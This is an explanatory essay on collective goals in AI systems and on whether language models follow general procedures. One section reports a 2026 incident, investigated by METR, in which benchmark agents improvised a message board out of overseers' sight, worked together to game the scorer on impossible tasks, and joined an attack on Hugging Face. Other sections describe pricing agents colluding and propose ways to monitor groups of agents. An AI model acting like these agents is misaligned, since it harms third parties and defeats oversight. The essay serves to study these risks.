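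Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a goal is always relative to a list of alternatives, but some attributions are still better than others. Replacing the cheese with bread, for example, would rule out some candidate goals. Their example with two mice is a bigger problem for anyone studying groups. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do, which depends in turn on what the second expects. MEG applies to one decision-maker in an environment that does not reason about it, and they argue that allowing for mutual influence quickly makes the calculation intractable.

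### When a group is an agent in its own right

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for group agency in a 2011 book. An agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how it would have them be, and the capacity to act on both when they don't match. A group that meets these conditions as a whole is an agent in its own right. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) draws on this work to suggest that groups of AI agents could have representations and motivations distinct from those of their members, as corporations do.

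A voting puzzle shows how a group's position can differ from its members' positions. Suppose three agents should install a software update only if it is both safe and necessary.

| | Is it safe? | Is it necessary? | Install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent even though each agent's own answers are consistent. The group can avoid the contradiction by voting on the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third, but it then installs an update that two of its three agents oppose. This result follows from the agents' votes and the procedure, but someone who knew only which agents favoured the update would predict the wrong action.

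A procedure like this separates a group agent from a crowd. The competitors at Plymouth had no way to hold a joint view and act on it, and Galton combined their guesses later.

### One model, many authors

Language models are the reverse case, because their training text comes from many people who did have goals. In 2022 Jacob Andreas argued that individual authors wrote the documents in that text, although no single agent with consistent beliefs wrote all of it. Working out what an author believes and wants makes the rest of a document easier to predict. A model should demand a refund when it continues a customer's letter of complaint, and perhaps refuse one when it continues the shop's reply. The same parameters produce both texts, so neither goal describes the model itself, even though each helps predict one of the texts.

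In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described chatbots as playing characters. They illustrated this with twenty questions. A human player chooses an object at the start. If you ask a model to reveal its object, then go back and sample the answer again, it may name a different one that also fits its earlier replies. The model apparently never settled on an object, although its answers read as if it had. This reasoning applies less well to a model that first writes the object down in a reasoning trace, since its later answers can depend on what it wrote.

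If this view is correct, a goal that appears in a conversation may belong to the character and vanish when the prompt changes. Such a goal could still do harm, as Shanahan and his colleagues pointed out. If given the tools, a character that resists being switched off could do the same damage as a system that really wanted to survive.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) presents evidence that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. It collects a model's choices across many scenarios and tests whether a single utility function could account for them. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can reproduce those choices, because A would have to score higher than itself. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options on average, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

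Coherence alone is weak evidence of a goal. A model that always chose the option with the longer name would never contradict itself. *Utility Engineering* also examines whether models value a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely they are. This expected-utility property is harder to satisfy by accident. Even a model that satisfied it might only be reproducing a consistent character or a widely shared set of opinions.

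In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined surveys meant to measure language models' cultural values. They found that the results changed with how the questions were presented, and that a model's answers on some issues poorly predicted its answers on others.

Both findings can be true. If the format of a question helps select a character, a model's choices could be coherent within each format and still differ between formats. A better test would fit a utility function to choices in one format and use it to predict choices in another, ideally choices with consequences instead of statements of preference. If the prediction held, it would greatly strengthen the case that the model has preferences of its own. Neither result identifies an internal state that holds a lasting goal. The experiments that come closest concern short-lived goals, such as ending a line with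 a particular rhyme.

### Pricing programs that start a price war and end it

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, which benefited the group as a whole, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed any of them to keep prices high.

Each program used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. It kept a table with an entry for every combination of last round's prices, s, and its own next price, p. After each round, it updated the entry it had used:

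Q(s,p) ← (1 − α)Q(s,p) + α[profit + δ max Q(s′,p′)]

Here α is the speed of learning, s′ is the new set of prices, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The maximum is over the program's possible next prices, p′. The table contains only estimates of one firm's profit, with no entries for an agreement or a rival's profit.

High prices could mean that the programs had not learned to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a round. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price. A program that had merely failed to discover undercutting would not be expected to respond this way.

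Such a response keeps prices high because it makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two firms each earn 10 per round at the high price and 5 at the low price, and a firm that undercuts the other earns 15. Undercutting gains 5 now. If the rival answers with two rounds of low prices before both return to the high price, and δ = 0.95, the undercutting firm loses 0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 5, or about 9.3. Undercutting would be profitable if the rival never responded.

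*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two practical barriers for such programs, which often need long training periods and may be exploitable by competitors. Language models are already trained and can follow plain-language instructions, so a firm could deploy them much faster.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language-model agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without instructions to collude. The same happened in auctions. Innocuous-looking phrases in the prompt substantially affected how high prices went. They identified the agents' concern about price wars as one cause.

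That finding makes the newer language-model agents a weaker example of a goal that no part plans for than the older Q-learning programs, which have no representation of a price war. A language model's training data presumably includes discussions of price wars, and an agent that keeps its price high to avoid one is planning for at least part of what the group achieves.

Agents can also collude by avoiding competition with each other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) placed agents in a market with several products, where firms choose how much of each product to make and prices depend on the total supply. The agents divided the market between them.

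Suppose two firms can each make two products at no cost, and each product's price is 12 minus the total quantity made of it. If both firms compete in both markets, each makes 4 units of each product, the price is 4, and each firm earns 32 in total. If each firm takes one product for itself, it makes 6 units, the price rises to 6, and it earns 36. But either firm could then earn another 9 in that round by making 3 units of the other's product, so dividing the markets requires both firms to pass up an immediate gain. Agents might do so because they expect retaliation, or because they never consider entering the other market. Forcing one agent to enter the other's market, like the forced price cut, would help distinguish these explanations.

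### How an aim spread among 1,200 agents

Pricing agents influence each other only through the market, but in July 2026 a much larger group of agents found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

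The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research analysed over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

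The agents had different tasks, but many had the same problem. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be solved in the intended way. An agent with one of these tasks could pass only if the automated scorer accepted something else, so a trick that worked for one agent might work for all. This gave the agents a common aim that was not in their instructions, in which they were told that other approaches would fail.

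The main board began when one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Requests for help were very common on that first evening, but the board soon filled with findings and suggestions. New arrivals could read what others had tried and often joined a project already under way.

Agents also used messages to keep projects going when their budgets ran low. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent the new agent a file of notes and handed over the work. The notes guided the new agent somewhat as a half-built nest guides termites, except that they described the aim in words.

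While it was active, the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts of the work. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor. That is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but about 90% of the assignments came from elsewhere.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 11 July, an agent posted a breakthrough, and hundreds of agents left other projects to build on it. METR's analysis identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack. Some of them assigned other agents to particular parts of the work.

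Orders account for only some of the participation. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined in the busiest period, and a participant could have several motives:

| Motive for joining | Participants out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
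| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A few held back, including one that decided the activity was malicious and stayed out entirely.

The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules did not always work. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before it went ahead, and others ignored requests to hold off.

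The group had leaders but no central planner, since no agent saw the whole situation or assigned everyone's work. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped running by early on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. But a large fraction of the other agents stopped at the same time, for reasons METR could not determine, so it is unclear how much the leaders mattered.

The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. They warn that the model made errors, tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint, and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The investigators did not have time to check the table of motives in detail.

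### Whether the members' own goals explain everything

Every member of these groups already had a goal, so the group's apparent goal might be only a summary of the members' goals. This objection is stronger in some cases than in others.

| Group | Goal that predicts its behaviour | Does an account without a group goal do as well? | Does a state representing that goal cause the actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
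| Q-learning programs | High joint profit | Yes, if it includes each program's learned response to a price cut | No, each table covers only one firm's profit |
| Language-model pricing agents | High joint profit | Unclear, since small changes in wording alter prices | Possibly, through concern about price wars |
| Agents on the July message board | Finding a way to satisfy the scorer | Mostly, but not when agents risked their own tasks for others | Probably, since agents changed plans after reading messages |

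Knowing that each Q-learning program maximises its own profit is not enough to predict high prices, because the same goal leads to low prices if rivals do not respond to undercutting. One also needs to know what the programs have learned to do after a price cut. With the programs' full Q-tables, one could calculate every price without mentioning a joint goal. The joint goal is a shorter description that still predicts what happens, so it is a good case of emergence but not of a goal in the strictest sense.

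The July agents mostly worked to pass their own tasks, and cooperating was a sensible way to do that. But some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail so that others could learn from the results, which fits this explanation less well. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists this in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) among the things she had not expected. She adds that agents did not try to benefit from others' work without contributing.

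The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because many volunteers thought they had already ruined their own chance of passing. One described its own utility as "maybe already near zero". Another agent planned a risky experiment but dropped it shortly before finishing, because the danger to its own task outweighed the likely benefit to the group. Others had also pressured some of the volunteers. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain much of their willingness to help.

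Another possible explanation is that the models are playing characters. A board full of assignments, deadlines and thanks reads like workplace records, and a model continuing such text might well act like a loyal colleague. Nobody has tested this on the July agents. One test would be to show new agents the same information as a plain list of facts and see whether as many of them volunteer.

Wherever their concern for the group came from, the agents wrote about "peers" and "the collective" in their reasoning. Many of them therefore represented the group's aim and planned for it. The pricing programs are a better example of a goal that no part plans for, although the July agents did far more damage.

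The two cases rank in the opposite order under List and Pettit's conditions. The message board held a shared record of what the agents knew, a set of written aims, and procedures for deciding who should act. These took the agents partway to being a group agent, although they broke their own rules too often for the board to settle many questions for the whole group. The pricing programs share only a history of prices, and each has a private table. A group can therefore come closer to being an agent because its members plan for it, and a group that is hardly an agent can still produce an outcome that nobody plans for.

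### Why testing the members is not enough

Developers who test one agent at a time could miss both kinds of behaviour. A pricing program would look like an ordinary profit-maximiser if its rival's price never changed. An ExploitGym agent tested alone has no other agents to help and no project to join. Testing agents singly could also miss a third example, the groups that followed the majority and settled on an option their members disfavoured.

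Tomašev and colleagues think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, could first appear as a "patchwork" of less general agents that pass tasks to one another. Most safety methods assume that it will arrive as a single model. Developers can test a new model before they release it, but a patchwork might have no release date, and it might become dangerous without anyone noticing.

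One proposal is to look for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across many subjects. Monitors could also track the hardest tasks any group completes, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether a stable core of closely connected agents forms.

A group may solve more problems only because it uses more computation, so monitors would need to compare systems that use the same amount. Heavy traffic between agents doesn't prove ability either. METR thinks the July agents reached some milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have, but it had difficulty telling how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

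Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and outside regulation. An automatic circuit breaker, for instance, could slow or stop activity when exchanges between agents suddenly multiply. Other tools would search for price-fixing among agents that are supposed to be independent. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, so that investigators could trace harm back through a chain of interactions.

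Most of this depends on knowing where agents interact. The July agents communicated through a channel that nobody had approved, and researchers told METR that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May. Rules for an official marketplace would not have covered such channels. A test of a group should therefore also check whether agents meant to work alone start working together.

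Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that several layers of protection are much safer than one only if they tend to fail for different reasons. They probably won't if the monitors are also language models, because models share many of their errors. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it about agents that included copies of the same model.

The forced price cut is a good model for testing groups because it revealed something that watching prices could not. A developer could remove a coordinator, delete a message that states the group's aim, or replace some members, and then see whether the group returns to the same outcome. Running the same agents without contact with each other would show how much of the behaviour depends on the group. OpenAI's July run provides part of that comparison, since most of its tens of thousands of agents never used the main board. But the agents that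 found the board usually had impossible tasks, so a fair comparison would have to match agents by task.

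## How to tell a general procedure from pattern matching

Comparing a group with the same agents working alone can show that working as a group affects the results, but not whether the group produces anything that wasn't already in the training data. Critics often say that language models are "only pattern matching", which can mean several things.

### What "only pattern matching" may mean

Suppose that a model reads "Ana has 17 boxes with 24 pencils in each. How many pencils does she have?" It could arrive at 408 in any of these ways:

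| Way of answering | How it gives 408 | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling stored text | The problem and its answer were in the training data | Problems that nobody has published |
| Following surface regularities | "In each" usually means multiply | "Ana shares 408 pencils equally among 17 boxes. How many are in each?" |
| Applying many narrow rules | One rule favours answers from 400 to 415, another favours answers ending in 8 | Problems that too few rules cover |
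| Carrying out a general procedure | It works out that it has to multiply, then multiplies digit by digit | Occasional slips, or a lack of space for the working |

All four result from fitting the model's parameters to data, so we can't tell which of them a model uses from the fact that it learned statistically. One model may also recall some answers and work out others.

The difference between a general procedure and pattern matching is a matter of degree. A table of every product of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries. The schoolbook method needs only the 100 products of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it also works for longer numbers. The partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models fall between the two.

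### The stochastic parrot

The best-known version of the criticism is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which was largely about the risks of building ever-larger language models. It recommended weighing the environmental and financial costs first, and documenting datasets carefully instead of taking in everything on the web.

In slides on the same subject, the linguist Emily Bender defines a stochastic parrot as a system that haphazardly stitches together linguistic forms from its training data "without any reference to meaning". She argues that people in conversation build a shared model of the world, while a system trained only on the form of language has no access to meaning. She also cites studies in which models did well on tests by using accidental clues in the datasets, the second way of answering in the table.

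The argument combines a claim about meaning with a claim that models work by "stitching together" text. A pocket calculator has no access to meaning, but it has a general procedure for multiplication. Evidence that a model follows a general procedure would therefore count against the "stitching together" claim without showing that the model understands anything. The argument also predates the widespread use of reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions, which gives a model some information besides the form of text.

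### Changing the names and numbers

If a model has memorised a problem, changing the details should make it do worse. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 primary-school problems from the benchmark GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

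Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In the pencil problem, one such clause might be that five of the pencils are shorter than the rest. A model that subtracts five is following the surface regularity that numbers in school problems are usually needed for the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and showing the models examples with similar distractions didn't fix this. The researchers suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating steps from their training data.

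Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. One model's best and worst scores on the 50 sets of new versions were more than 12 percentage points apart. The paper treats this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but occasional slips alone would produce a gap that large. If a model has a 0.85 chance of getting each problem right, whatever the names and numbers, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 points, so the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 16 points apart.

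Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined the drop from the original problems to the new versions in 20 of the models. They used the equation

log[p/(1 − p)] = aᵢ + bV + cγ

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, aᵢ is how easy template i is, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. The last term accounts for the difficulty of calculating with large numbers. In it, γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a problem, so the pencil problem has γ = log 17 + log 24, or about 2.6.

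When they left out the last term and tested each model separately, b differed significantly from zero for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also had larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match them. Accounting for the larger numbers explained the result for four of the eight models. For five of the eight, the difference was no longer significant with any of four other prompt formats, such as asking for a short computer program.

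A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that nothing changed, particularly with only 100 original problems. The fact that 21 of 25 models did better on the originals could still be due to chance, because every model answered the same 100 problems. If those happened to be slightly easier, all the scores on them would have risen together. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the test with irrelevant clauses, which produced the largest drops, and they left out OpenAI's models.

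Later work suggests that distractions are now less of a problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the same 100 problems in seven ways and gradually increased the intensity of each change. Of the models it tested, only GPT-4o mini, a small model, collapsed when the problems contained distracting text.

Passing doesn't prove that a model has a general procedure, either. The templates have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them. A large set of narrow rules could also handle new numbers in a familiar range. Much longer numbers would be a harder test of such rules, but a model could then fail because of an arithmetic error rather than the wrong method.

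### Looking for an internal model of the situation

Researchers can also look inside a network to see whether it tracks the situation its answers are about. Board games suit this because the researchers know the true position. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on written sequences of moves in the game Othello and found that probes could read the board from its internal state, though a network would not need a board if it merely recalled whole games. When they altered this internal board, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

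Finding a network's representation of the board with a probe is weaker evidence than altering that representation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a probe may be able to read several different descriptions of a situation from one network, and it can't show which one the network uses. They therefore tested how a trained network learns a new task. Someone who knows Newton's laws should need only a few examples to work out the forces on a planet.

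Researchers trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

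The researchers searched for the formula that best described the network's force predictions. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law, so the search did not cause the errors.

Predicting an orbit doesn't require the law of gravity. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer could learn either description, depending on how they trained it. In earlier work, Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the network started training with no information about which tokens were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates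 and added noise during training to teach the network to correct small errors.

| Positions the network could use | How well a probe could read the ellipse (R²) | How well a probe could read the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| Last 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

The researchers' restriction explains much of the second row. If x is the planet's position and Δt the time between observations, then

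x_next ≈ 2x_now − x_previous + a(Δt)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that has only two positions can't predict the next one accurately without working out something like a. The simulations also used one planet at a time and a sun of constant strength, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not alter the force to see whether the predicted path changed.

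Fitting an ellipse is itself a general procedure for a planet orbiting one star, since it works for orbits the network has never encountered. It would fail if a second star pulled on the planet, whereas Newton's law would still apply. A claim that a model has a general procedure should therefore include the range of cases it covers. (The network that fitted ellipses also made more accurate predictions than the one that tracked forces, so a better score is no guide to which description goes deeper.)

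Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They trained networks further on small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. They then measured how often a network gave the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The transformer scored 0.703 after learning from millions of games and 0.708 without this training, though four other types of network did improve after learning from games. When the researchers trained networks to reproduce the board, the networks often produced boards that contained mistakes but allowed the same legal moves as the true ones.

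This suggests that the networks kept little more than the information they needed to predict legal moves. That coarse-graining of the board is useful for the original task but little help with a question such as which player has more pieces. This result doesn't contradict the experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, because a network can use an internal representation of the board to predict moves without using it to learn something else.

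### Tracing answers to training documents

To find out whether a model recalls an answer, researchers can also estimate which training documents made that answer more likely. Retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too long. They use an influence function instead, which approximates the effect of giving a document slightly more weight in training:

influence of d on q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

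L(q) is the model's loss on the answer q, and L(d) is its loss on the document d. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and H describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. A large positive value means that giving the document more weight would have made the answer more likely.

If a model recalls that 17 × 24 = 408, documents containing that product should have the most influence on its answer. If it carries out a procedure, the most influential documents should explain multiplication, perhaps with other numbers, and the same documents should help with many different products. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) favours the second explanation for reasoning.

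Such a result would be evidence against recall, but it would not show that the model learned the procedure in the documents, because worked examples could also teach surface regularities or narrow rules. The estimates are approximate because H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model. Researchers can also usually search only a sample of the training data, so they could miss a document that contains the answer.

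### Problems with no published solution

A model can't recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had found the solutions in existing papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, hadn't known of those papers.

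In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set up a more careful test for the research organisation Epoch AI. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

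In further attempts, mostly with larger budgets, Astra solved three more conjectures. One, from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists. The researchers reported all their completed attempts, including 172 on conjectures that Astra never solved, so the successes can be compared with a known number of failures.

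Astra solved one conjecture six times and another four times. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think each group of solutions contains three distinct arguments. This is weak evidence against recall, since a model that had memorised a proof would be more likely to repeat it.

More solutions have appeared since. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. That count includes solutions from anyone, on any budget, so it isn't comparable with Astra's score of 2.

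Failure on this benchmark is hard to interpret, because a model may find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier result by an OpenAI model. The written proof took 18 pages, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The Lean version had to build a deep theorem from first principles, while the written proof could cite it.

Solving an open problem is also limited evidence of a general procedure. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a solution often recombines known ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method. Astra could draw on an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It could also use Lean to reject bad steps, so the network may have proposed steps using narrow rules while Lean filtered out the errors, which would make the combined system more reliable than the network alone.

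Games with unfamiliar rules come closer to testing learning. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and goal by acting. People can solve every game. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

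That harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that also kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model. A low score can therefore reflect lost memory rather than an inability to work out the rules.

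In one set of runs with the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. It could hardly have done this by trying moves at random. Its notes listed objects, their coordinates and the effects of actions in a compact notation of its own. But ARC Prize cautions that the games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Practice on similar games in training could have taught Astra which kinds of rules to expect.

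### Which explanations survive

These results exclude some forms of pattern matching much more firmly than others:

| Result | Recall of stored answers | Surface regularities | Many narrow rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model does equally well with new names, numbers and distractions | Excluded, unless it trained on the new versions | Unlikely for the features that changed | Possible |
| Astra proves or disproves open conjectures | Excluded for complete solutions, possible for individual steps | Can't replace a valid proof, but may have helped to find one | Possible, with Lean rejecting bad steps |
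| Astra wins unfamiliar games | Excluded if the games were not in its training data | Unlikely, because it must discover what its actions do | Possible |

It is hard to rule out a collection of narrow rules from behaviour alone, because a large enough collection can imitate a general procedure on any fixed set of problems. As the problems become more varied, the collection has to grow, and a general procedure becomes the simpler explanation. Looking inside the network can settle some cases, as it did for arithmetic, where the network turned out to use narrow rules. Nobody has identified the complete method by which Astra found its proofs.

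### What a claim of collective intelligence needs

Even conclusive evidence of a general procedure would not be evidence of collective intelligence. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers works for every pair, and one person or a short program can carry it out. A collective can also only repeat its data. For example, the agents that settled on the letter "A" as their convention were amplifying a preference each already had.

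A claim of collective intelligence in a machine learning system needs evidence that the system solves problems its training data doesn't already answer, and that the combination of its parts produces that success. For a group of agents, the second condition means that the group beats a single agent with the same information and budget, and loses that advantage when the agents can't exchange anything useful.

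Astra's proofs provide good evidence of the first kind and almost none of the second. Astra's software let it delegate work to copies of itself, but the benchmark run included no comparison without delegation. Adamczewski and Bloom report that agents that could delegate were no more accurate than a basic agent on a related set of open conjectures.

Both kinds of evidence should come from the same experiment, since a group may generalise on one task and benefit from cooperation on another. Several agents could play an unfamiliar game in which each sees only part of the board. Comparing them with a single agent that sees the whole board and has the same total budget would show whether the group is worth having. A second group could receive messages from a different game, which would keep the amount of communication the same but remove its useful content, much as the null models for synergy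 remove the link between agents. If only the group with messages from its own game learned to win, the content of those messages would be responsible.

When the parts are the people who wrote the training data, the equivalent is a question that none of them could have answered alone. Abreu and colleagues asked such questions by combining invented facts from two simulated experts, and their model got most of them wrong unless it wrote out the intermediate step. For real text, one could train one model on writing from a few authors and another on the same amount of writing from many, then test both on new problems. If only the model with many authors solved them, and no small group of authors covered the same subjects, its success would depend on combining what different people knew.

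## Cultural record, capable tool or social intelligence

People who agree on how well a language model performs can still disagree about what kind of thing it is. It might be a new way for people to use what others have written, a tool with impressive abilities but no intelligence, or a participant in a society that is intelligent as a whole. Prominent researchers have defended each of these views, and one researcher has publicly supported two of them.

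### A technology for using what others know

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) set out the first reading in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They compare large models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. Print is a cultural technology because it changed how people pass on what they have learned. Markets are a social technology because they turn what many people know and want into a form that others can act on. Farrell and colleagues think large models do both jobs and that it is a basic mistake to see them as intelligent agents in the making.

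On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Library card catalogues also connect readers with absent authors. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the paper's four authors, later wrote that worrying about uncontrollable AI makes about as much sense as having nightmares about catalogues going feral (Shalizi, 2025, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*).

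Unlike a catalogue, a model can write a letter. Shalizi argues that a model can continue a prompt nobody has written before because it treats the prompt as similar to others that look different on the surface. This smoothing also determines which differences the model ignores. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) calls the result information retrieval and synthesis. In the fuller text of that talk, which the economist Brad DeLong (2026) republished under the same title, Shalizi points out that models produce text they could never have memorised. Shalizi thinks they do this by learning formulas, such as the standard layout of a scientific paper, and that much of human culture is formulaic too.

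Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun to describe what models lack. Intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them, while intellect is intelligence that a community has stored in symbols, habits and conventions. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks a language model gives people access to intellect, or at least to the part of it that is online, without adding any intelligence of its own.

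### What a summary leaves out

The price of tin in Hayek's example is a lossy summary, because nobody can tell from it who needs tin or why. Farrell and colleagues describe election results, economic statistics and large models as lossy summaries too. Farrell and Shalizi extended the idea in *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They call such summaries coarse-grainings, the term that Krakauer and colleagues use for emergence, and find them well outside physics. Macaques, for instance, exchange signals of submission that add up to a rough consensus about which monkey would win a fight, so no monkey has to remember every past encounter.

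A summary's omissions can benefit some people at the expense of others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, dealers sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Owners of the elevators that stored the grain learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to raise its grade. The farmers who had sold them grain felt cheated, but struggled to explain what was wrong with a system that looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar disputes over language models, which may be even harder to put into words because nobody knows exactly what a model's internal summaries discard.

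Models are most likely to fail on unusual cases, because training rewards good performance on average. Suppose that 99% of the letters to a government office raise familiar problems and 1% raise something new. A model that handles every familiar letter correctly and every new one wrongly scores 99%. One that gets 98% of the familiar letters and all of the new ones right scores only about 98%. The first model has the better average, but the office may most need to read the new letters. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that in public consultations, language models are good at grouping the common comments but poor at spotting the rare one that tells officials something they didn't know.

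### What children could do and models could not

Farrell and colleagues argue that cultural technologies would be pointless if people did not keep producing new ideas to pass on. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2024) had tested whether the models of the time could produce new ideas themselves. They asked models to discover new uses for tools and new causal structures, and compared their answers with children's.

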